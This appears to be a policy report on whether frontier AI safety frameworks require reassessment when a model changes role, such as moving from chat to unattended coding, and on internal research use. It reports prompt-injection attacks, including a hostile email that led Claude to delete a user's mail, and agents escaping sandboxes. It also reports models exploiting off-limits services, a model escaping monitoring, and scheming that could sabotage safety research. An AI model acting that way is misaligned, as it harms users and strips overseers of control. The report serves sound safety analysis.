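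Testing the model at full strength in March would have avoided the problem, and OpenAI's elicitation instructions call for this. The scope rule therefore works for weaker models about as well as the original elicitation did.

Now suppose Heron has already reached High and has a Safeguards Report written for chat. OpenAI lists claims such a report can include, some about malicious users and some about a misaligned model that causes harm on its own. The table shows how six of them apply to the overnight product.

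| Claim in the chat report | After the move to overnight coding |
|---|---|
| Malicious users can't get harmful help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks | Unsupported, if the tests covered only chat |
| Monitors catch malicious users before the harm becomes unacceptable | Unsupported, if the monitors read messages and not commands |
| Only trusted people have access | Still holds, if the customers are the same |
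| The model can't carry out tasks autonomously | False, since customers are paying for autonomous work |
| People and AI monitors oversee the model's actions and prevent harm | Doubtful, since nobody is watching overnight |
| The model lacks the permissions or output channels to cause harm | False, since Heron now has a terminal and can submit code |

A report that relied on any of the last three claims is hard to call "reasonably applicable" afterwards. So for a High-capability Heron, version 2 is best read as requiring the developer to produce a new Safeguards Report before launch. The existing Capabilities Report might still apply if the March testers had used a terminal and long runs.

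OpenAI's guidelines are less clear about what the new report must contain. For a model with High cyber capability, they call for safeguards against misuse before external deployment, but safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment. Heron's overnight product is an external deployment. OpenAI also lists "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long harmful sequence of actions without human direction, as a subject for further research. One "potential response" it gives is a misalignment report for any model with High or Critical capability in a tracked category. So a developer could meet the cyber guidelines by studying how hostile customers might misuse Heron, without settling whether it must also study what Heron does unasked.

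OpenAI further narrows the Preparedness Framework's scope by defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that deletes a company's database while running overnight falls far short of that. Other parts of OpenAI's safety work deal with smaller harms, but a change of role that raises only those risks doesn't have to go through the Preparedness Framework.

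### Use, time and light checks in the Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, according to the announcement. The new document sets a lower threshold for harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An unattended agent that slipped harmful code into a popular software package could plausibly cause that much financial damage.

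The document also has a clearer trigger for changed use. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will complete a systemic risk assessment and update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the model's risks. The Model Report records the model's risks and safeguards. The document's examples are use of the model or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk, material changes in capability through further training, and serious incidents.

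Heron's new role fits the example about use. The clause doesn't require a plausible chance of reaching a new capability threshold, so it could apply even if Heron were weaker. OpenAI says it will update the report "as appropriate", but doesn't specify here whether the assessment has to finish before the new use begins. Because the clause refers to OpenAI's own systems, it is easier to apply to a product OpenAI builds than to one a customer builds from the same model.

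Another passage could make the use trigger much more precise. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it documents why, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. For Heron, the March document might have listed "the model can run commands without a person's approval". The September request would then match a condition the company had already written down, and nobody would need to argue about whether the change was material. The benefit depends on how specific the March conditions were. A condition such as "significant changes in risk" would postpone the argument until September.

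Under the framework, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable frontier models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice.

The exception for unchanged capabilities could let the six-month check miss a change of role. If Heron has the same weights and "capabilities" means what the model can do at its best, the September check could end as soon as it finds capabilities unchanged, even if overnight use had grown from nothing to 1,000 runs a day. The clause on changed use would still apply, since the six-month check is in addition to it. But a calendar check is most useful for finding gradual changes that nobody has reported, and the exception could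 end this one before it finds them.

The exception for an imminent successor is understandable, because the new model gets its own assessment. But that assessment helps less if customers keep using Heron in their overnight jobs after the successor arrives. The check also covers only the most capable models, so an older model can take on a new role without triggering it.

OpenAI's framework allows, but does not require, lighter evaluations between full assessments to see whether the company needs to add safeguards or update its report. Triggers include the release of an updated model and reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have materially changed. A lighter evaluation would suit Heron well because it takes little effort and could show whether a full assessment is worthwhile.

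### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The current version ties assessments to releases. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. It continues until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one.

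Heron has already had its first external deployment as a chat assistant. Whether the overnight product counts as a later version with "meaningful new capabilities" depends on what the company means by capabilities. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, a terminal gives Heron new contextual capabilities but doesn't change its absolute ones. Heron can now delete a database, which is a new capability if the phrase refers to the product but not if it refers to the model. The rest of the framework favours the model interpretation, because its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, describe what a model could enable someone to do.

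Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes applying mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. The company later updated that post to include the version 3.1 change. Both measures should give earlier warning about a stronger model, but they don't address a model of unchanged strength that moves to a riskier job.

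Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, defined as four times the effective compute. It also required one after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, measured in calendar time because the company had no better metric. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment at other times.

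As under the 2023 policy, Heron's move does not set off the capability trigger. It does set off the time trigger, but only because the developer assessed Heron in March and the product team made its request in September. If the team had launched in June, the product would have run for three months before the next assessment, which is also the average wait for a launch at a random point in the six-month cycle. At 1,000 overnight runs a day, that is about 90,000 runs. Even at the lowest failure rate considered earlier, one in 100,000 decisions, those runs would contain about 450 failures.

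The comprehensive assessment in version 2.2 also focused mainly on dangerous capabilities. Even a well-timed assessment might have confirmed that Heron was no better at building weapons but not examined its overnight behaviour.

Version 3.0, in force from February 2026, replaced this schedule with Risk Reports, which Anthropic planned to publish every three to six months. The reports cover how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together, so they have more room than capability tests to address a model's role. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must also publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. No equivalent clause covers a new role for an existing model. The next Risk Report should take the role into account if it has become important to the overall risk, but Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the report before launching.

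The old policy guaranteed a narrow test of a particular model by a particular date. The new one covers a broader subject but leaves the company more freedom to decide how much attention any one deployment gets. For Heron, a Risk Report would be more useful than another round of capability tests if it were good, and less useful if it were vague.

### The same move under seven frameworks

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) calls for evaluating new frontier models before deployment and re-evaluating deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully enhance their "underlying capabilities". The word "underlying" seems to exclude adding a terminal to an unchanged model. Microsoft, whose 2025 framework is also called the *Frontier Governance Framework*, screens models during and after pre-training, and again before deployment. It would screen the model again for the overnight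 product only if it treated a second product as a second deployment.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) has an unusually concrete condition for deployment, which is that the system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Anyone can check a number like that, but it measures answers to questions. Chat refusals carried over poorly to some of the browser agents that Kumar and colleagues tested, so a developer could apply xAI's test again on the day of the move and still learn little about the new role.

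The table shows what each framework would require when Heron moves from chat to unattended coding with the same weights.

| Framework | Events that fire a review | Result for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | New external models, stronger agents, changed conditions that undercut existing reports, unexpected capability gains | Required if Heron is at High and its chat report no longer applies. Probably not required if Heron is far below High |
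| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Material changes in capability, use or integrations, serious incidents, a six-month check | Required for models under the EU's AI Act if the new use materially increases risk. Light tests are discretionary |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | First external deployment, later versions with new capabilities or better performance | Not mentioned, unless new tools count as new capabilities |
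| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025, replaced) | Fourfold effective compute, six months | Required in September because of the date. Discretionary before then |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months, a significantly more capable model | Left to the next scheduled report. Earlier review is discretionary |
| Amazon (2025) | New frontier models, updates that enhance underlying capabilities | Not mentioned |
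| Microsoft (2025) | Stages of training, deployment | Unclear, since it depends on whether a new product is a new deployment |

Only OpenAI's two documents list a change in conditions or use as a reason for reassessment. Both require it only after someone at the company has judged the change to be significant or material.

### How much discretionary wording guarantees

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) sorted the provisions of version 2 by whether the text demands, encourages or merely allows an action. They found that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of known AI risks and allows OpenAI's chief executive to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities.

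Under the framework's appendix on decisions, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risks. OpenAI adds that leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. These powers act as a check only if the board or the committee hears about the decision.

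A blog post from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is more favorable to version 2 and credits it with clearer thinking about how evaluations and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same objection applies to the changed-conditions clause, which doesn't quantify "significant" or give a test for "reasonably applicable".

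Limited record-keeping makes this worse. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning, and to publish information about major deployments. If a product team decides on its own that overnight coding is a minor change, no report reaches the group and it has no decision to document. Neither the board nor an outsider can then tell whether someone judged the change harmless or nobody considered it. Employees can raise concerns about violations of the framework, but only if they know about the change.

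The developers argue for judgement partly because fixed rules have a poor record. OpenAI's 2023 rule set a clear trigger, a doubling of effective compute. Less than two years later, OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A company that relied only on the 2023 trigger could have missed some of the most important improvements of the period. A fixed rule for roles might become outdated in the same way. If it listed terminals and browsers, a team could connect Heron to a payment system without triggering a new assessment.

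OpenAI made a more general version of the argument on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared industry standards and accepts that interpreting them "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". The remark is about rules that bind several companies with different technical approaches, so it isn't a defence of the Preparedness Framework's wording. But it also applies to changes of role, which are at least as varied as technical approaches.

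Judgement can also lead to more caution than a rule would. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. A rule that applied stronger safeguards only above a fixed score would have left those models with weaker ones.

The events of 2026 give some evidence of how discretion works under pressure. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but version 2 was still in place when Astra reached that level in September 2026. Version 2 also called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for Critical capability. OpenAI specified some in blog posts. In August, it said that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused, while some that met the new security requirements continued.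 Defenders of this discretion can say that the company adapted faster than a formal revision would have allowed, though critics can reply that it wrote the standard when it needed to meet it.

The Hugging Face breach makes it harder to trust the company's judgement. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The scope rule in version 2 depends on a similar estimate, since the first step is to judge whether a deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. If that estimate is too low, the company won't start the review that might have corrected it.

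As part of its response to the breach, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its model Sol. After the August finding about Astra, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools, so nobody has to decide whether giving the model a tool is a significant change. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computing power used to run the model), though this varies widely between workloads.

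The critics are therefore right about how changes get noticed, because whether Heron has gained a terminal is a matter of fact, and a framework could require the team to report it to the Safety Advisory Group every time. The developers are right that weighing a change takes judgement, since no list of tools can settle whether an eight-hour coding agent still fits a safety argument written for chat. Version 2 leaves both reporting and assessment to discretion. OpenAI's new monitoring rule sets a fixed trigger for its strongest models, but the trigger only turns on a monitor, so a model can gain tools under that rule without anyone reopening its Safeguards Report.

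## What developers tested again when chat models became agents and coding tools

Developers publish safety tests when they launch agents, whether or not their frameworks require it. Most of these tests appear in a *system card*, a developer's report on how it assessed a model or product. Four launches between July 2025 and November 2026 show what such an assessment contains: ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Cyber. Claude for Chrome put existing models into a new role, but the other three launches also introduced a new model, so it is hard to tell how much of any of their results came from the role.

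### ChatGPT agent and hostile web pages

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers ChatGPT agent, which combined two earlier products. Operator was an agent that used a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking, and deep research searched many sources and wrote reports. OpenAI also added *connectors*, which let the agent read a user's data in services such as Google Drive, and a terminal with limited network access.

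Giving an agent several tools at once makes *prompt injection* more dangerous. In this attack, someone hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. An attacker might instruct the agent to open the user's salary records and type them into a form. If the agent had only a browser, this would work only if the user were logged in to a site that holds those records. OpenAI acknowledged that the impact could be higher than in earlier launches because the agent had more tools.

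OpenAI ran new tests for this attack and for several others that a chat model would never face. For some of these tests, it also had results for two versions of Operator, one built on GPT-4o and the other on the reasoning model o3. The table gives the share of cases in which each agent behaved correctly.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 82% | 89% |
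| Doesn't leak data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Doesn't fetch sensitive data and then leak it | 67% | 58% | 75% |
| Asks the user before a consequential action | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 92% | 98% |

ChatGPT agent did best on the first test and worse than the o3 version of Operator on the other four. The difference in confirmations is tiny, but failures on the financial test rose from 2% to 11%. On the third test, which is the closest to the salary example, the new agent failed in a third of cases. If OpenAI had tested only whether the agent ignored stray instructions, it would have recorded an improvement and missed the worse results on the other tests.

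The prompt-injection cases in the table come from scenarios testers found while attacking the product, so ordinary browsing would produce far fewer failures. They also test the model without the product's filters and monitors. OpenAI didn't publish a figure for the model with those safeguards in place, so readers can't tell how many of those attacks would have succeeded against a customer.

The agent did better on the confirmation tests. OpenAI thinks the 91.0% result is too low because of flaws in the test. The agent asked for confirmation first in at least 99.9% of cases that involved purchases, changes to file permissions or high-stakes messages. Staff also tried eight tasks by hand in which the agent might share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. This is weak evidence, because by the calculation used earlier for Heron's clean trials, the result is compatible with a failure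 rate of up to 31%.

OpenAI launched the product with restrictions that made up for some of the weak results. In sensitive settings, such as a logged-in bank account, the agent paused if the user stopped watching. The terminal could fetch only images, certain datasets and related information. OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory feature, which an attacker might have tried to read. It said it might revisit each of these three restrictions later. Lifting a restriction would be a convenient trigger for re-assessment, because it has a date and a responsible team. In the card, OpenAI doesn't commit to any particular test before lifting one.

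Some of the safety work came from earlier products, including the pause and the confirmations, which had been part of Operator. OpenAI also repeated its usual chat tests on the new model. It performed about as well as o3 on standard disallowed requests and jailbreaks, and generally better on a harder set of long conversations. Repeating these tests was worthwhile because the model was new, but they cover only conversation, and the laboratory comparisons of chat and agent behaviour give little reason to think the results predict what an agent will do.

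The chat tests compare two models as chatbots, and the browser tests compare models as browser agents, so neither set isolates the effect of the role. To isolate it, OpenAI could have tested o3 in the new product with every tool attached, or given the new model the same harmful requests with and without tools.

### Biology, cyberattacks and the browser

OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of recent gains, each of which might look minor alone, could together take a model past it. This avoided the moving baseline that hid the growth in Heron's running time.

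Outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, are consistent with much of the agent's added risk coming from its tools. SecureBio gave the agent 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, and the agent got them wrong too. Of ten questions that required searching the scientific literature, the agent answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio concluded that the agent performed at about o3's level except where a task benefited from finding and combining many sources. These samples are very small, and the model was also new.

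Partway through SecureBio's testing, the agent appeared to change, a problem that anyone testing a product from outside may face. It had been working through long chains of searches and code, but it began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. On the questions asked during that period, it scored below o3. A reviewer who kept only the score would have an unusually reassuring baseline for a product that no longer worked that way, so the baseline has to include the scaffold and its settings on the day of the test.

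For cyberattacks, OpenAI found little difference from o3 and rated the agent below High. It gave the model a full set of attack tools and tested it on hacking puzzles and two simulated networks. It focused on results with web browsing turned off, so that the model couldn't look up published solutions to the puzzles. This is a reasonable test of the model's own skill, but browsing was one of the agent's main new features, and a real attacker would use it. The finding of little difference therefore applies to the agent without browsing. OpenAI does describe its scores as likely lower bounds.

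OpenAI handled another baseline problem well by rerunning o3 and the smaller o4-mini when it replaced its hacking puzzles with a harder set. Models score roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, so without the reruns, a new agent as capable as those two models would have looked much weaker than them.

The High rating brought in new safeguards, some of them suited to an agent. An automated filter picks out anything related to biology and passes it to a second model, which assesses how dangerous it is. Both cover all of the agent's traffic, checking tool calls as well as messages and final answers. In OpenAI's tests, the filter caught 96% of biology content, and the second model caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set.

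### Existing models in a browser

Claude for Chrome is the clearest of the four cases. In August 2025, Anthropic released a browser extension that let its existing Claude models, already sold as chat assistants, read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The launch post, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, focuses on what the browser added.

Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, prompt injections succeeded in 23.6% of cases. In one successful attack, a hostile email said that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. A chat assistant with no access to a mailbox can't do that, so nearly all of this risk came from the new role.

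The safeguards lowered the rate to 11.2%. They included permissions for each website, confirmation before actions such as purchases, blocks on some categories of site such as financial services, revised system prompts, and classifiers to detect suspicious instructions. The rate fell from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four browser-specific attacks, such as instructions hidden in parts of a page that people can't see.

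An attack success rate of 11.2% is high for an agent that reads many pages. If each attack independently has that chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 70%. Anthropic evidently didn't consider this good enough for a general launch. It limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers of its most expensive consumer plan and said it would use what it learned to improve the safeguards.

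In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards, and opened the extension to every subscriber on that plan. The company called even 1% a meaningful risk. At that rate, the same ten attacks would succeed at least once about 10% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the model and used a different attacker, which adapted its attempts to what worked, so the fall from 11.2% to 1% doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards alone.

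This sequence is close to what a re-assessment trigger should produce. Anthropic identified a new affordance, measured the harm it made possible, limited the launch based on the result, and measured the harm again before widening the launch. It could do this in a few months partly because a successful injection is easy to recognise. Harm that an agent causes without an attacker is harder to test for with a set of 123 cases.

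### GPT-5.3-Codex and unattended coding

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, from February 2026, assesses a new model in a role that earlier Codex models had already filled. The company started from its assessment of the coding product and examined how a stronger model changed it. It carried over the High rating for biology and the safeguards it was using for other models in the GPT-5 family.

OpenAI treated the model as High for cyberattacks for the first time, again as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In response, it brought in closer monitoring for misuse and a programme that gives vetted security workers fuller access. The launch later drew a complaint under California law.

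Some of the card's tests have no chat equivalent. A coding agent can wipe out work with one careless command, and OpenAI had found that Codex models were more likely to do so when they came across edits they hadn't made themselves. It trained the model alongside a simulated user who kept changing the same files, and rewarded the model for leaving those changes alone. The refusal experiments don't cover this kind of harm, which nobody requested. The product also runs the agent in a sandbox, with network access off unless the user turns it on.

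By September 2026, OpenAI had a broader way of looking for unrequested harm. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra set off about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation built on real work covers the long, routine sequences of decisions that make up most coding. But it predicts future behaviour well only if future work resembles the tasks it used, and tasks from OpenAI's engineers may differ a good deal from those of a small company that leaves Heron running overnight.

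In the same tests, Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions, according to Campus Technology. A developer who upgraded an overnight coding product to Astra might therefore get a better-behaved agent but find this common safeguard less effective, and would have to test both.

### Security models that refuse less

In the launches so far, developers tried to preserve refusals as the model's role changed, but OpenAI deliberately removes many of them for security work. People who defend networks need working attacks to test their defences, and a model that refuses to write attacks can't help them do that.

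OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security workers two levels of access. Daybreak Blue is meant for most defenders, and Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically to find and exploit flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes one of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was built on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to refuse fewer of the riskier requests. In testing, it responded to 95% of requests for advanced attack work. Sol responded to 1.5%, and the version available through Daybreak Blue to 2%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

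So none of Sol's refusal results could be carried over, and the safety argument had to depend on who could use the model and what OpenAI could see them doing with it. The change in behaviour was far larger than any the laboratory studies found between chat and agents, but it was hard to overlook because OpenAI made it deliberately.

GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November 2026. It is a version of Astra trained further for the same work, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as more capable and better at staying within the limits researchers set. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

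A comparison with Astra is harder to interpret because Astra refuses so many tasks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in another test, RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused every one. Astra's score of zero therefore doesn't measure its skill. OpenAI also compared the two models on tasks that Astra did attempt. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber still did better on most of them, and only this comparison shows that the specialised training increased capability.

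OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Cyber on a risk specific to its role. Security testers may attack only the systems they have permission to attack, so OpenAI gave the model hard ExploitGym problems with a tempting but off-limits service nearby. Without any special instructions, the model exploited the forbidden service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. It never exploited the service when given the safety instructions that customers' deployments use.

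That is a large improvement, but the test may make the model look better than it is. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the model's training included a simulated evaluation built to resemble the Hugging Face incident. A model trained on one version of a temptation may resist similar ones without resisting others. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to explain how Astra's own version of this test related to training. The company added that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to GPT-6 Cyber's perfect score.

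Dragos, an outside company that specialises in the security of industrial equipment, put the model in a mock power plant and told it almost nothing. The model worked out which machines controlled the plant and found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages protective relay data. OpenAI refined its safeguards afterwards, ETV Bharat reports. A general hacking benchmark would not have shown how the safeguards handled requests to interfere with such machines.

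OpenAI also used the model on its own systems. In controlled tests, agents running GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers, according to Help Net Security. This also matters for ordinary coding products, because safety assessments of unattended coding agents usually assume the sandbox will hold. Developers have to review that assumption once a model can break out of a sandbox. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It still recommends that customers use sandboxing, review actions and have humans oversee risky work.

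OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the level it had already given Astra, and released it to selected Daybreak Red customers. By default, requests must come from OpenAI-approved networks. International Business Times Australia cautions that independent verification of the results is limited. The scope figures in particular come from OpenAI, which designed the test, trained the model and decided on the release.

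### Wider roles without a new release

On the day it launched GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Without safety instructions, the older model had gone out of bounds nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6 Cyber. Customers' deployments come with instructions, which may well close much of that gap, and OpenAI may have planned the wider access from the start. Still, OpenAI widened access to the less reliable model when nearly all the published safety results concerned GPT-6 Cyber.

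OpenAI tends to publish safety tests when it releases or updates a model. When it updated two existing models in October 2026, it ran new tests of prompt injection and of whether the models obey restrictions and respect automatic review of their actions (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). Later that month, it issued an addendum to the Astra card for a variant called GPT-6.1 Terra. Even a modest update therefore leads to new agent tests, while a product whose use has changed greatly over six months on the same weights gets none unless someone decides to test it again.

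Customers can change a model's role without any decision by the developer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users let Claude Code work without step-by-step approval in 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Those experienced users had moved closer to the unattended coding role, and many would have done so with the same model and product version.

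Experienced users may have made up for some of this by interrupting Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. On the most complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as people interrupted it. But an interruption can't undo an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible.

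Automatic approval also removes a safeguard that assessments rely on. Suppose Heron asks for approval before 91 of every 100 consequential actions, about as often as ChatGPT agent did in its test. If a person reads each request, nine actions go ahead unchecked, but if the user has turned on automatic approval, all 100 do, even though Heron's test score would be the same.

The average share of unsupervised sessions can fall while their number rises. Suppose Heron has 1,000 experienced users who each run one session a day, and 40% of those sessions need no approvals. Then 1,000 new users join, and 20% of their sessions need none. The average falls to 30%, but the number of unsupervised sessions rises from 400 to 600 a day. A developer that tracked only the average would conclude that supervision had improved. Such growth is plausible, since Claude Code's user base doubled within weeks in early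 2026.

Few of the published triggers would apply to such a change. The clauses in Google DeepMind's and Amazon's frameworks depend on a new or improved version, which this change doesn't involve. OpenAI's clause on changed deployment conditions fits better, but every example in it is something OpenAI does. The closest fit is the clause in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on use that materially increases risk, because it doesn't depend on who made the change. Someone would still have to compare the usage data with what the last assessment assumed. Anthropic has the data and published it as research, but version 3.0 of its policy doesn't specify a level of autonomy at which the company must reassess a product.

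A developer could avoid much of this by assessing each product at the most permissive settings it allows. If Heron's testers had turned off every approval, switched on the network and let it run for the maximum time, no customer could later move it outside the tested conditions by changing a setting. Testers could count a control like the pause in ChatGPT agent, which the product enforces whatever the user prefers, but they would not count confirmations that users can switch off. Some products would fail this assessment at launch and need tighter limits. The number of unsupervised runs could also still grow far beyond what the testers expected, and the developer would have to track it separately because the settings don't show it.

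## Internal research use with broad permissions

A developer's own staff can give a model permissions that no customer could, such as permission to edit the software that monitors other models. Journalists and outside researchers may notice when customers change how they use a product, but outsiders learn about internal use mainly when the company decides to describe it.

### More permissions and fewer safeguards

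The case for treating internal use as a separate risk comes largely from *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025). The report begins by noting that a company uses its strongest model internally before anyone else can use it. The company may never release the model if automating its own research is worth more than selling the model.

The internal version may also have fewer safeguards. Researchers often use *helpful-only* models, which comply with any request, because refusals interfere with experiments. A company also has less reason to refine a model for its employees than for customers, whose complaints could damage the company's reputation.

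Stix and colleagues sort an internal model's permissions into reading, writing and executing. Heron could read its successor's training code and the rules its monitors apply, write new training code, and merge that code into the company's main repository. A human engineer would normally approve the merge, unless there was too much code for people to check. This was conjecture in April 2025, when Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was no public evidence of what internal models could access. Some evidence has appeared since. OpenAI's staff can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026.

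Internal research also affects later models. A bad edit by Heron in a customer's repository harms that customer's software, but a bad edit to the filter that removes dangerous material from training data may let the next model learn from that material, which would affect everyone who uses that model. Stix and colleagues are most worried about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such a model could sabotage safety research or help train a successor that shares its goals. In 2025, the evidence for scheming came from controlled tests, where models did it rather incompetently. But the concern about later models doesn't depend on scheming, because an accidental mistake in a data filter would also reach the next model.

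Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that staff may be able to rewrite a model's system prompt or connect the model to other tools, and so redirect it by accident or on purpose. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments, adding one paragraph to the system prompt greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. A researcher could make an edit of that size in a minute without telling anyone.

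Release clearly carries more risk of some harms, though. An internal model has no anonymous users trying to build weapons. Its users have contracts and managers, and the company can monitor every session and shut the model down. Stix and colleagues limit their claims to highly advanced systems and expect weaker ones, with a few exceptions, to pose little severe risk when used internally. So the argument is strongest for harm caused by the model itself or by an insider, and for models capable enough to do research with little help.

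### Why release dates make poor triggers

Suppose Heron's successor finishes training in January, staff start using it in February, and the public gets it in June. A safety test tied to public release would come after four months of internal use, or not at all if the model were never released. By June, the successor might have written much of the code for the next model.

Moving the trigger to the first day of internal use would close that gap, but it wouldn't cover changes made afterwards. Kwon and Casper argue that customers push developers towards distinct, stable versions, because a product that changes every day is hard to build on. Developers don't face that pressure with internal systems. Staff can fine-tune a model on company data one week and connect it to a new database the next without calling the result a new version. A rule that relies on version numbers would therefore miss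 many of these changes.

The boundary of an internal system can be just as hard to find. Suppose Heron can't run commands on the training cluster but can send requests to another model that can. A reviewer who checked Heron's permissions would find nothing alarming. Kwon and Casper see such a system as a node in a network rather than a product, with no single checkpoint that covers the combined risk.

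The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now emerge earlier, during development.

### What the frameworks require before internal use

Stix and colleagues recommended more than the companies' own frameworks require. They proposed that companies test for scheming before internal use, grant access in tiers according to need, and write a system card before internal deployment as well as before release. They also proposed a board to supervise decisions on internal deployment and a team to supervise the deployment itself.

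If Heron moved from answering staff questions to running experiments, the clause on internal agents in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework wouldn't apply, because Heron's weights are unchanged and don't advance the capability frontier. Only the clause on changed deployment conditions could still apply.

The framework calls for misalignment safeguards at High cyber capability if there is "large-scale internal deployment", though *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* qualifies even that reading with "probably". The scale of internal use is hard to judge. If 20 researchers each run 500 copies of Heron, the deployment has only 20 users but 10,000 agents.

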